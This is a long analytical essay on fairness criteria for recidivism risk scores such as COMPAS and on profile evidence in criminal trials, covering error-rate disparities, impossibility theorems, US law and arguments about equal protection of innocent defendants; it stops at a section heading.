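ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 records found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as a reoffender if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor violations. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. The reporters treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because,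 according to Northpointe's guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do.

These are the results for the black and white defendants whom ProPublica could follow for long enough:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
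| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Share of higher scorers who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS failed both halves of the test, with gaps of about 20 percentage points between black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have a low score.

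When ProPublica assembled these data, it mistakenly dropped people it could not follow for a full two years if they had not reoffended, but kept some who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the mistake, which lowers the overall share of reoffenders from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates barely change because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates also barely change. The last row of the table is less certain because the extra reoffenders make a higher score look more reliable than it was.

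### Northpointe's reply

In July 2016, Northpointe's researchers responded with the kind of comparison in that last row. Higher-scoring defendants reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, so a judge could give the same score the same weight for everybody. According to ProPublica, which reviewed the reply and stood by its own findings, the company dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The reasoning is that a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether they will reoffend.

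Three criminologists who had no wish to defend COMPAS in particular reached a similar conclusion in September 2016. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed 5,278 of ProPublica's cases using the standards that psychologists apply to educational tests. On those standards, a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. They found these reoffending rates:

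| COMPAS category | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Knowing a defendant's race did not significantly improve predictions once the defendant's score, age and sex were known. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time among black defendants and 69% among white defendants. The small differences in the table are evidence against the charge of bias, since black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants in the same category. The gap was larger for violent crime, where 47% of black defendants and 38% of white defendants in the high category had a new arrest.

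Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's method. Northpointe had designed the reoffending scores for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. The scores express probabilities, and ProPublica had turned them into yes-or-no predictions by grouping medium with high. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white ones. This weakens ProPublica's figures more than its conclusion. The gap shrank from 20 points to 9, but black defendants who did not reoffend went from being twice as likely as white ones to get the worse label to almost three times as likely. The false negative rates remained unequal, rising to 62% for black defendants and 80% for white ones.

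### The arithmetic behind the disagreement

Chouldechova showed how the two findings fit together. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. It contains p × N reoffenders, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing this by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

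FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This equation holds for any tool that flags some reoffenders. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that 60% of flagged people reoffend in each group and that the tool misses 35% of reoffenders in each. The false positive rate is then 45% in a group with a base rate of 51% and 28% in a group with a base rate of 39%. These base rates are close to those in Broward County.

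A designer can choose which measure differs between the groups. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 28% while keeping PPV at 60%, the tool would have to miss about 60% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. To equalise both error rates, the designer would have to let PPV differ, so flagged people in one group would be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in the other.

The equation also splits the gap that ProPublica found into three factors. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The higher base rate among black defendants contributes a factor of 1.63, and COMPAS flagging 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones contributes a factor of 1.38. The slightly higher PPV for black defendants narrows the gap, with a factor of 0.85. The base rate therefore had the largest direct effect but didn't produce the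 gap alone.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores that express a probability, with no threshold. The score must be calibrated in each group, and its average must be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and also among people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

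The proof needs only simple algebra. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which rearranges to x = p × (1 + x − y)

If x and y are the same for two groups with different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if 1 + x − y is zero. Then x must be zero and y must be one, so every non-reoffender gets a score of 0 and every reoffender a score of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

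Psychologists had noticed the conflict forty years earlier, while arguing about tests for jobs and college admissions. Long cites a 1976 article by Hunter and Schmidt, who wrote that two definitions of a fair test, roughly calibration and equal false positive rates, "almost invariably conflict". He adds that the computer scientists who rediscovered the problem mostly ignored this work.

Risk tools other than COMPAS have shown gaps of this kind. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army reported that another widely used tool had wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans in a work-release programme as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white participants. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on data from the National Institute of Justice. All four flagged a larger share of black than of white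 non-reoffenders, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Joshi calls staying out of prison the "positive" outcome, so the paper reports these gaps as differences in true positive rates. They are much smaller than the gap in Broward County, which suggests that their size varies considerably between tools and populations.

### A different threshold for each race

The simplest way to equalise the false positive rates is to change the threshold for one group. In the figures from Flores and colleagues, if medium and high scores both count as higher risk, 22% of white non-reoffenders are flagged and 42% of black ones. If only high scores count, the black rate falls to 14%, so a threshold somewhere inside the medium band would bring it to about 22%. Some medium scores would then count as higher risk for white defendants but not for black defendants, although the two groups reoffended at almost the same rate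 within that band.

Long argues that when a score is calibrated and base rates are unequal, equalizing false positive rates would require officials to detain some white defendants while releasing black defendants who were just as likely to be rearrested. He accepts a separate threshold for a group that detention harms more, but one based on the size of that harm rather than on the base rate.

Equalising both error rates is harder, because moving a group's threshold lowers one of its rates and raises the other. Hardt and colleagues showed that adding randomness always makes this possible. The procedure would choose at random between two thresholds for some people in the better-predicted group, which makes its decisions about that group less accurate.

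In a criminal trial, different thresholds would mean a different standard of proof for each race. Suppose that, as in the example of groups X and Y, a single standard convicts a larger share of innocent black defendants than of innocent white ones because the evidence against black defendants is stronger on average. To equalise the rates, jurors might have to be 95% sure before convicting a black defendant and 85% sure before convicting a white one. If the evidence left a 10% chance of innocence, a white defendant would be convicted and a black defendant acquitted. Even people troubled by unequal error rates may find this hard to accept.

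### What American law allows

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone equal protection of the laws. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" when a government treats people differently because of their race. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that such a policy must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling government interest. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) concludes that separate risk-score thresholds for each race would be at serious risk of being ruled unconstitutional, although he thinks they would sometimes be the best policy. He compares them to affirmative action, which the Supreme Court then allowed within limits. In 2023 the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so the comparison now gives such thresholds even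 less legal protection.

A separate standard of proof would face a further obstacle. In 1970, the Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for every criminal conviction. A state could not equalise error rates by lowering the standard below that level for one group. It could only try to raise the standard for the other, and strict scrutiny would still apply.

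The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The rule does not cover criminal courts, but it shows that Congress has considered separate thresholds and rejected them in a closely related field.

Courts have been more permissive about the use of sex in risk scores. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same score overstated women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of gender in COMPAS because it made the predictions more accurate. That argument supports calibration, but not adjusting a calibrated score to equalise error rates.

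The Constitution does not require equal error rates either. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law is not unconstitutional just because it affects a larger share of one race than another. A defendant who could prove only that a tool had a higher false positive rate for black people would probably lose an equal protection claim.

States could still require equal error rates by statute, but the statutes that Nguyen and colleagues describe do not. California requires agencies to publish the accuracy of their pretrial tools by race, gender and type of offence, along with the risk levels the tools assign. COMPAS was about equally accurate for both races even though its error rates differed, so overall accuracy does not reveal that gap. Illinois forbids its statewide tool to discriminate by race, gender, education, socio-economic status or neighbourhood, and New Jersey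 has a similar rule for pretrial recommendations. As they describe them, neither provision defines discrimination as unequal error rates, so a court could read either as requiring calibration instead.

An early version of a 2019 Idaho bill would have stopped the state from using a pretrial tool until someone had shown it to be free of bias. The version that became law dropped this condition. It requires the builders of pretrial tools to open their data and documents to public inspection, and it stops them from claiming trade secrets to keep this material from defendants. Outsiders can use the information to calculate error rates, but the law sets no standard for those rates.

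### Closing the gap without separate thresholds

If better predictions closed the gap, officials would not need to choose between the two criteria. A tool that made no mistakes would satisfy both. In *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello and Gong tested whether a tool approaches that ideal steadily as it gains information. They built a simulation in which 20 characteristics determine whether each person has the outcome, such as defaulting on a loan. Eight are distributed differently in two groups, so one group has a higher base rate. They trained a series of models, starting with no information and adding one characteristic at a time.

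As the models gained information, their predictions became more accurate, and the share of positive predictions that were correct became more similar in the two groups. But the gap in error rates sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened as a model gained a characteristic, and it closed only when the model had no information or all of it. When the models used only characteristics unrelated to group membership, the group with the higher base rate had the lower false positive rate. Those models lacked the characteristics that set the group apart, so they underestimated its risk.

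Di Bello and Gong conclude that classification parity deserves little weight, because pursuing it can mean throwing away useful information. Their simulation shows that the size of the gap in error rates between groups is a poor guide to whether a tool is improving, but this may not settle the moral question. Someone who believes that innocent people have a claim to equal risk of error can accept that the gap moves unpredictably and still regard any widening as a drawback. Di Bello and Gong also acknowledge a limit to collecting more information, because the more characteristics a model uses, the fewer past cases match any one person and the less reliable its estimates become.

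Even without perfect predictions, the conflict is not quite as complete as it first appears. Long writes that a single threshold on a calibrated score must produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. That is true of COMPAS and common in practice, but it is not a mathematical necessity. In this example every score is accurate for both groups:

| Score (chance of reoffending) | Group A | Group B |
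|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350 people | 240 people |
| 60% | none | 80 people |
| 20% | 350 people | 220 people |
| 10% | none | 160 people |
| Base rate | 350 of 700 = 50% | 300 of 700 = 43% |

If officials flag everyone with a score of at least 60%, the false positive rate is 20% in both groups (70 of 350 non-reoffenders in A, and 80 of 400 in B). The false negative rate is also 20% in both (70 of 350 reoffenders in A, and 60 of 300 in B). This is consistent with Chouldechova's equation because the share of flagged people who reoffend differs, at 80% in group A and 75% in group B. It is also consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues because the average scores of non-reoffenders differ between the groups.

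Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), whose result Di Bello and Gong cite, worked out the conditions under which calibrated scores of this kind exist. But the equality depends on the threshold. If officials raised it to 70%, group A's false positive rate would stay at 20% and group B's would fall to 12%. To create the equality on purpose, a designer may also have to give one group coarser predictions than the data would allow.

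In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024), Nielsen and Stewart instead relax calibration. They propose a condition called spanning, which all calibrated scores and some uncalibrated ones satisfy. They prove that spanning, unlike calibration, is compatible with equalized odds even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. The impossibility therefore depends on how strictly one defines the calibration requirement. But a score that satisfies only spanning can mean different things for different groups, which calibration was meant to prevent. The main question about spanning is therefore whether it preserves enough of what people wanted from calibration.

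### What equalising costs

To see why separate thresholds have a cost, consider how an official should choose a single one. If correct decisions cost nothing, Long's formula for the best threshold reduces to

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If needlessly detaining someone is four times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, the official should detain people whose risk is above 4/5, or 80%. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one would put the threshold for conviction at about 91%. If the official lowers the detention threshold to 70% for one group to equalise error rates, the new rule will detain a person in that group with a 75% risk. Detaining this person has an expected harm of 0.25 × 4 = 1, while release has an expected harm of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Any departure from the 80% threshold does more expected harm than good by the official's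 own standard, unless the harm of a mistake differs between groups.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of fairness conditions in 2017, using the Broward County data. They compared the rule that best protected the public with rules that detained the same number of people but also met a fairness condition. Equalising the false positive rates increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the original rule would have released. The estimates for statistical parity were higher, at 9% and 17%. All these estimates come from one county and use new arrests for violent crime as the measure of violent crime.

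Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used the same county's data but found that imposing standard fairness conditions on models of reoffending need not reduce the accuracy that matters. In their view, it can even improve predictions of violent crime. They argue that rearrest data exaggerate racial differences, that common models exaggerate them further, and that earlier researchers counted every departure from those data as a loss.

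The two results conflict less than they seem to. A fairness condition can't improve a rule that is already the best available for its purpose, because the condition only narrows the choice of rules. It can help if the rule has the wrong target, for example if a model predicts any new arrest when the court cares about violence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues started from a rule designed to predict violent crime and measured how much worse the condition made it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai show that tools in use may be far enough from the best rule that a fairness condition does little harm. In that case, however, changing the target might do as much good as equalising the error rates, or more.

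A compromise is to allow a small gap between groups' error rates. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimising a weighted total of mistakes while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a fixed distance of each other, with 5% as an illustration. This makes a solution easier to find and should reduce the loss of accuracy, but the paper reports no measurements on real defendants. The proposal restricts only false negative rates, so it would not protect innocent people from an unequal risk of detention or conviction. Broward County's gap of 20 points in each rate would still exceed the 5% tolerance.

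### Is the false positive rate the right thing to measure?

Huq, a law professor, thinks both sides of the COMPAS dispute were measuring the wrong thing. He gives four reasons for not focusing on false positives. Officials who decide on bail cannot know which defendants are false positives, so he doubts that they can be at fault for how those mistakes are distributed between groups. American law also tolerates many false positives in policing and bail, since a police officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop someone in the street. Using one threshold for groups with different risks mathematically produces unequal false positive rates, and equalising them could needlessly burden the minority. Finally, detention harms families and neighbourhoods whether or not the detained person would have reoffended.

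The last reason matters most to Huq. He proposes asking whether a tool does more harm than good to black Americans as a group, counting the crimes it prevents as benefits. Much violent crime is between people of the same race, so black communities would receive most of the benefit of preventing violence by black defendants. He concludes that one threshold for everybody is probably right for serious crimes. For minor crimes, the wider damage from detaining black defendants may outweigh the smaller benefit, in which case he would set a higher threshold for them. His argument for separate thresholds does not rely on equal error rates.

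His reasons carry less weight in a criminal trial. American law tolerates needless street stops, but it treats the conviction of an innocent person as a grave injustice. Jurors can't know which defendants are innocent, yet people routinely judge trial procedures by how often they convict the innocent. Punishing a guilty person may hurt a family as much as punishing an innocent one, but the innocent person also suffers an injustice, which is the moral harm Dworkin described. Huq's measure of net benefit to a group leaves out this harm, so a procedure that convicted many innocent people could score well on it, provided that it prevented enough crime.

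The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects more generally that a score's statistical properties reveal little about what happens to people when officials use it. Judges may ignore a score, or follow it for some defendants and not others. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) gives an example from Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. She examined more than a million criminal cases from around that time. The law changed how judges set bail, but it led to only a small increase in releases, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial went up. Once she accounted for differences between regions, racial disparities in detention did not change.

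Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe examined which defendants the Broward County judges detained. The 805 black defendants ProPublica counted as false positives had scores that were too high in hindsight, but some may have been released the same day, and some defendants with low scores may have stayed in jail. Narayanan's objection is weaker for criminal verdicts, where a false positive is already a conviction, not a score a judge might ignore.

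## What does the test say about convictions that rest on past acts and bad traits?

A judge decides which evidence a jury may hear, much as a designer decides which facts about a person go into a risk score. Di Bello and colleagues open their argument about trials with a case in which a judge must make this decision. A man is on trial for sexual battery. The victim testifies against him, but no physical evidence supports the testimony. The prosecution therefore wants to tell the jury that he has committed similar acts before, grew up in a violent household and was abused as a child. Research suggests that people with such a history are more likely than others to commit sexual battery. A jury could not convict him on these facts alone, but they might persuade hesitant jurors to believe the victim.

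All of this is profile evidence, meaning evidence that the defendant has a property associated with committing that type of crime. The example mixes things the defendant did with things that happened to him, and a real prosecution may use only one kind. In *Ronald McLean v. State of Florida* (2006), a Supreme Court of Florida case that Di Bello and colleagues cite, the profile evidence consisted only of past acts. An eight-year-old boy accused the defendant, a relative, of molesting him during an overnight visit, and a medical examination found no physical evidence. The prosecution supported the boy's account with testimony from a 27-year-old man, who said the defendant had repeatedly molested him from the age of twelve, and the jury convicted the defendant.

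### How the evidence creates a gap between groups

A trait such as childhood abuse is more common in some groups than in others, so evidence of it counts against more people in the groups where it is common, including innocent ones. For some of these innocent people, the other evidence falls just short of proof, and adding the trait is enough for the jury to convict. The false positive rate therefore rises more in those groups than in groups where the trait is rare.

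To show that the traits are unevenly spread, Di Bello and colleagues cite a report to the US Congress on child abuse. It found that maltreatment was significantly more common among children in poor households, and that 8.8 in every 1,000 black children had suffered serious harm, compared with 4.6 in every 1,000 white children.

In an example with two groups, 1% of innocent defendants in each group face evidence so strong that the court convicts them whether or not it hears about the trait. Another 10% face borderline evidence, and the court convicts them only if it also learns that they have the trait. The rest of the innocent defendants go free either way. Among guilty defendants, 60% face strong evidence and 30% face borderline evidence. The trait is unrelated to the strength of the other evidence, but it is more common in group A than in group B, and more common among the guilty than among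 the innocent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent defendants with the trait | 40% | 20% |
| Guilty defendants with the trait | 60% | 40% |
| False positive rate without trait evidence | 1% | 1% |
| False positive rate with trait evidence | 1% + (40% of 10%) = 5% | 1% + (20% of 10%) = 3% |
| False negative rate without trait evidence | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate with trait evidence | 100% − 60% − (60% of 30%) = 22% | 100% − 60% − (40% of 30%) = 28% |

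The court satisfied classification parity before it admitted the trait evidence, but now it fails on both error rates. Innocent members of group A are more likely to go to prison than innocent members of group B, and guilty members of group A are less likely to avoid it. This happens even if nobody in the courtroom knows or cares which group a defendant belongs to.

The trait is also weaker evidence against members of group A, because so many innocent people in that group have it. It is 1.5 times as common among the guilty as among the innocent in group A (60% compared with 40%), and twice as common in group B (40% compared with 20%). A jury that gives it the same weight for everyone gives it too much weight in group A, too little in group B, or both. To correct this, jurors would have to treat the same childhood as stronger evidence against one race than against another, and many people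 would find that as objectionable as a separate standard of proof.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how common the trait is. If the shares of innocent defendants with the trait were the 0.88% and 0.46% from the report to Congress, the false positive rates would be 1.09% and 1.05%, a gap too small to notice. The report's shares count harm in a single year, so the share of adults with such a childhood is certainly larger. Still, a court could regularly use a rare trait and cause almost no gap between races, even though each innocent defendant with the trait would face a much higher risk of conviction than before.

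### What equal rates leave out

Under classification parity, the trait evidence is unfair only because it produces a gap between the groups' false positive rates. A court can therefore meet the criterion whether or not it protects innocent people. It could exclude the trait, which would bring both false positive rates back to 1%. Or it could admit evidence of a second trait that is more common in group B. Suppose that 20% of the innocent in group A and 40% in group B have this second trait, that the two traits are unrelated, and that either is enough to tip a borderline case. Then 52% of the innocent in each group have at least one of the traits, and both false positive rates are 6.2%, which is higher than either group's rate was before.

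A trait that is equally common in both groups raises no problem under the criterion. If 30% of the innocent in each group had the trait, both false positive rates would be 4%. But that 4% would be an average of an 11% risk of conviction for innocent people with the trait and a 1% risk for those without it. The risk would be higher for those with the trait because the court would convict them on either strong or borderline evidence.

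Someone could reply that people with the trait are also a group whose error rate the court should equalise. This is plausible for a trait such as a criminal record, which affects a person's chances of getting a job or a home, so former offenders might count as a socially salient group. It is less plausible for others, such as a gene variant. But if unequal risk is what makes profile evidence unfair, it is hard to see why an innocent defendant's complaint should depend on whether people outside the courtroom treat those with the trait differently.

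### The evidence in three cases

Di Bello and O'Neil (2020), in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, argue that profile evidence wrongs innocent defendants whatever the profile is. They begin with Neng and Lee Vue, two Hmong brothers from Laos. In 1992 officials watched a parcel of baskets arrive at an apartment the brothers had rented. The baskets had raw opium woven into them. The brothers said they had rented the apartment for other people and knew nothing about the opium. At their trial, a customs supervisor estimated that 95% of the opium smuggling cases in the Minneapolis area involved Hmong people. The jury convicted both brothers.

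Di Bello and O'Neil combine this estimate with the Hmong share of the local population, 6%, to calculate that a Hmong resident was (95/6) ÷ (5/94) ≈ 297 times as likely as anyone else to be trafficking drugs. This number calls for some caution. In *United States of America v. Neng Vue* (1994), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, said the supervisor was describing smuggling cases that his own office had identified or investigated. If officials paid more attention to parcels addressed to Hmong households, the 95% would partly reflect that attention. His office had also taken part in only about 100 monitored deliveries in five years, so even a 297-fold difference would leave the great majority of Hmong residents innocent.

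The appeals court thought the evidence was sufficient for a conviction, but it reversed the convictions because it could not be sure that the testimony about ethnicity had made no difference. It called formal equality before the law "the bedrock of our legal system". In *State v. Vue*, a rape case, a Minnesota appeals court likewise agreed with the defendant that expert testimony about Hmong culture was improper stereotyping. Both courts objected to evidence about ethnicity, so one could accept their decisions and still allow other kinds of profile evidence.

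Di Bello and O'Neil want to explain why people also resist profiles that do not mention ethnicity. In their example Prior Burglary, someone with a burglary conviction is 125 times as likely to commit burglary as a member of the general population. In Bad Environment, 20% of men who grew up in broken homes, are addicted to drugs and have no job go on to commit serious violence, compared with 0.1% of the population. Suppose other evidence leaves two suspects equally likely to be guilty, and only one fits this profile. Di Bello and O'Neil calculate that the profile would raise his probability of guilt from 50% to about 99.5%.

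Di Bello and O'Neil also consider a variant of the MAOA gene that doubles a carrier's chance of violent and antisocial behaviour. They think it seems wrong to use the gene against carriers at trial, even though nobody recognises carriers as a group in daily life. The objection cannot be that the evidence is statistical, since courts rightly admit statistics about how rare a DNA profile is. Nor can it be that jurors will overestimate the evidence, because using it would still seem wrong even if jurors weighed it perfectly.

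### Deterrence and autonomy

One explanation, from the legal theorists Enoch, Fisher and Spectre, is based on deterrence. The threat of punishment deters people only if committing a crime makes punishment more likely. Profile evidence can be used against a person who fits the profile whether or not they commit the crime, so it makes their chance of punishment depend less on their choice.

Di Bello and O'Neil reply that this matters only when profile evidence is nearly enough to convict someone by itself. The earlier example supports them. Among people who stand trial, someone without the trait has a 1% chance of conviction if innocent and 60% if guilty, a difference of 59 percentage points. For someone with the trait, the chances are 11% and 90%, a difference of 79 points. Here, admitting the evidence gives people with the trait a stronger reason not to commit crimes, even though it also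 makes the innocent ones more likely to be convicted. Di Bello and O'Neil add that the state owes effective deterrence to the whole public. If the evidence weakened deterrence, the defendant would have no more right to complain than anyone else, so deterrence cannot explain why using the evidence would wrong him in particular.

Another explanation is that profile evidence fails to respect defendants as autonomous people, because it treats them as members of a group. Di Bello and O'Neil think that treating people as individuals means being open to evidence that they are exceptions to generalisations, not ignoring the generalisations. An employer who rejects an applicant because of an old conviction, and refuses to look at years of good work since then, fails to do this. A court can admit profile evidence and still treat the defendant as an individual if it lets the defendant answer that evidence.

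The legal scholar Amit Pundik takes a more radical view in *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*. He suggests that the way courts determine culpability implicitly assumes that blameworthy conduct comes from free will that nobody could predict. On that view, evidence that predicts crime has no place in deciding guilt. He admits that the view is counterintuitive and relies on strong metaphysical assumptions. We often predict free choices. For example, we expect an honest friend to return a lost wallet, and we don't think the friend deserves less credit because we predicted it.

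### The right to equal protection

Di Bello and O'Neil base their own explanation on a right to due protection, the right of every innocent defendant not to face an excessive risk of conviction. A risk is excessive if the state could reduce it further and the importance of not convicting the innocent would justify the burden of doing so. This right allows unequal risks, because protecting some people is a greater burden.

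Di Bello and O'Neil illustrate this with education. Guilty people without a college degree are more likely than guilty graduates to commit further crimes after an acquittal, so mistaken acquittals in that group do more damage. A state that considered only due protection could therefore convict defendants without degrees on a lower standard of proof, or try them before six jurors and graduates before twelve. An innocent defendant without a degree would surely object. Due protection cannot explain the objection, since by assumption the harm from additional mistaken acquittals would outweigh the benefit of the extra protection. The right to equal consideration that Dworkin defended cannot explain it either, because the state cares equally about both defendants and treats them differently only because mistaken acquittals do more harm in one group. Di Bello and O'Neil conclude that innocent defendants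 also have a comparative right, which they call equal protection, not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges.

Their argument against profile evidence applies this right. Lawmakers who consider admitting Bad Environment know in advance that prosecutors will use it against defendants who fit the profile and cannot use it against anyone else. Jurors who reason well are more likely to convict when the evidence is stronger. (Di Bello and O'Neil call this calibration, but they do not mean the calibration of a score.) So admitting the evidence raises the risk of conviction for innocent people who fit the profile and leaves it unchanged for those who do not. In symbols, if T is 1 for people who fit the profile and 0 for everyone else, the right requires

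P(C=1 | T=1, Y=0) = P(C=1 | T=0, Y=0)

This is the equation for equal false positive rates, with the profile in place of race. The probabilities are those a reasonable lawmaker would assign before any particular crime takes place. Di Bello and O'Neil are less sure that guilty people have a right to equal chances of escaping conviction, so they do not insist on equal false negative rates. They note that anyone who accepts that right could extend the argument to the guilty.

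The right therefore protects the person with the 11% risk in the earlier example, even when the trait is equally common in every race. Admitting a second trait to balance the races could satisfy parity, but it would make matters worse under this right, because it would give another group of innocent defendants a complaint. Di Bello and O'Neil allow that profile evidence could reduce an inequality if the people who fit the profile started with an unusually low risk. They think this rarely happens, because many people who fit incriminating profiles already have worse lawyers.

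The argument from education does not by itself establish Di Bello and O'Neil's conclusion. The complaint in its example may seem so strong because the number of jurors has nothing to do with whether the defendant committed the crime. But Di Bello and O'Neil assume that a prior burglary does bear on whether the defendant committed this one. Someone could hold that the state must not give innocent people unequal protection for reasons unrelated to guilt, and still accept unequal risks that come from relevant evidence. Di Bello and O'Neil need the stronger claim that even relevant evidence is unfair if lawmakers can tell in advance which innocent people it will endanger.

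### Eyewitnesses, traces and motives

All incriminating evidence endangers some innocent people, so the right would be absurd if it ruled out all of it. Di Bello and O'Neil distinguish profile evidence by asking whom it could incriminate, judged from the position of lawmakers before any crime has happened. Only people with a burglary record can have that record used against them. But lawmakers cannot name a type of defendant whom eyewitness or DNA evidence could never incriminate, because anyone might fit an eyewitness's description or have DNA that matches a sample from a crime scene.

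They treat motive evidence the same way, although it closely resembles profile evidence. When a prosecutor proves that the defendant had recently fought with the murder victim, the jury relies on the generalisation that people who fight with someone are more likely to kill them. But the generalisation matters only because of who the victim was. Anyone might have quarrelled with somebody or stand to inherit from somebody, and lawmakers can't know beforehand whose death would make that incriminating.

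These kinds of evidence still put some people at higher risk of mistaken accusation. An analysis that Di Bello and O'Neil cite found that a white eyewitness is 56% more likely than a black one to misidentify an innocent black suspect. People who live in high-crime areas are also near crime scenes more often, so witnesses have more chances to pick them out by mistake. Di Bello and O'Neil answer that good jurors would notice this. The strength of testimony depends on how much more often witnesses accuse the guilty than the innocent. If witnesses accuse the innocent members of one group more often, their testimony against that group is weaker and should persuade the jury less. Di Bello and O'Neil argue that this offsets the higher risk of accusation, so the risk of conviction does not rise.

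The offset is not reliable, however. Suppose that witnesses accuse 50% of the guilty in each of two groups, but 5% of the innocent in the first and 10% in the second. The testimony multiplies the odds of guilt by 10 in the first group and by 5 in the second. If the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 50%, the testimony raises it to 91% in the first group and 83% in the second. A jury that requires 90% will convict only the accused in the first group, so it will convict 5% of the innocent in that group and none in the second. A jury that requires 80% will convict the accused in both groups, including 5% of the innocent in the first and 10% in the second. In both cases, rational jurors expose the innocent in the two groups to unequal risks of conviction, as a single threshold often does when the evidence differs between groups.

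So weighing eyewitness testimony correctly does not by itself secure equal protection. Di Bello and O'Neil can still point out that better witnesses or more careful police procedures might reduce the gap for eyewitness testimony. Jurors can equalise the effect of profile evidence only by misjudging it, because its correct weight is always more than zero against people who fit the profile and zero against everyone else. But this makes the contrast between the two kinds of evidence a matter of degree.

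### Is the right too broad?

Di Bello and colleagues, one of whom had co-written the equal protection account, later concluded that the account covers too much. In their example, investigators of a burglary find footprints in US men's size 10. The footprints can incriminate only defendants who wear that size, so an innocent man with size 10 feet runs a risk that an innocent man with size 9 feet does not, yet nobody thinks it unfair to use the footprints as evidence.

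The 2020 account can handle this example, because before the burglary no shoe size was more dangerous to have than another, so the lawmakers did not expose men with size 10 feet to a higher risk. The more general worry is harder to answer. Di Bello and colleagues observe that people's physical, temperamental and genetic traits will always affect their risk of wrongful conviction. For example, if jurors tend to read sweating and hesitation under questioning as signs of guilt, lawmakers can predict that allowing cross-examination will endanger nervous innocent people more than calm ones. Di Bello and O'Neil could say that rational jurors would allow for nerves, but someone whose truthful testimony is unconvincing has a weaker defence even with a perfectly fair jury.

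Di Bello and colleagues respond by returning to socially salient groups and asking how a person's group affects the verdict, which also changes how they treat shoe size. This narrows the right to cases where race, sex or class is at work. The carrier of the gene variant then has no complaint, and neither does a defendant with a violent upbringing, if such upbringings have nothing to do with race, sex or class. A broad principle can explain why these people seem to have been wronged, but it also gives a complaint to people who do not seem to have one. The two versions differ on whether an innocent person's higher risk is unfair in itself, or only when it follows existing social divisions.

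### Does it matter that past acts were chosen?

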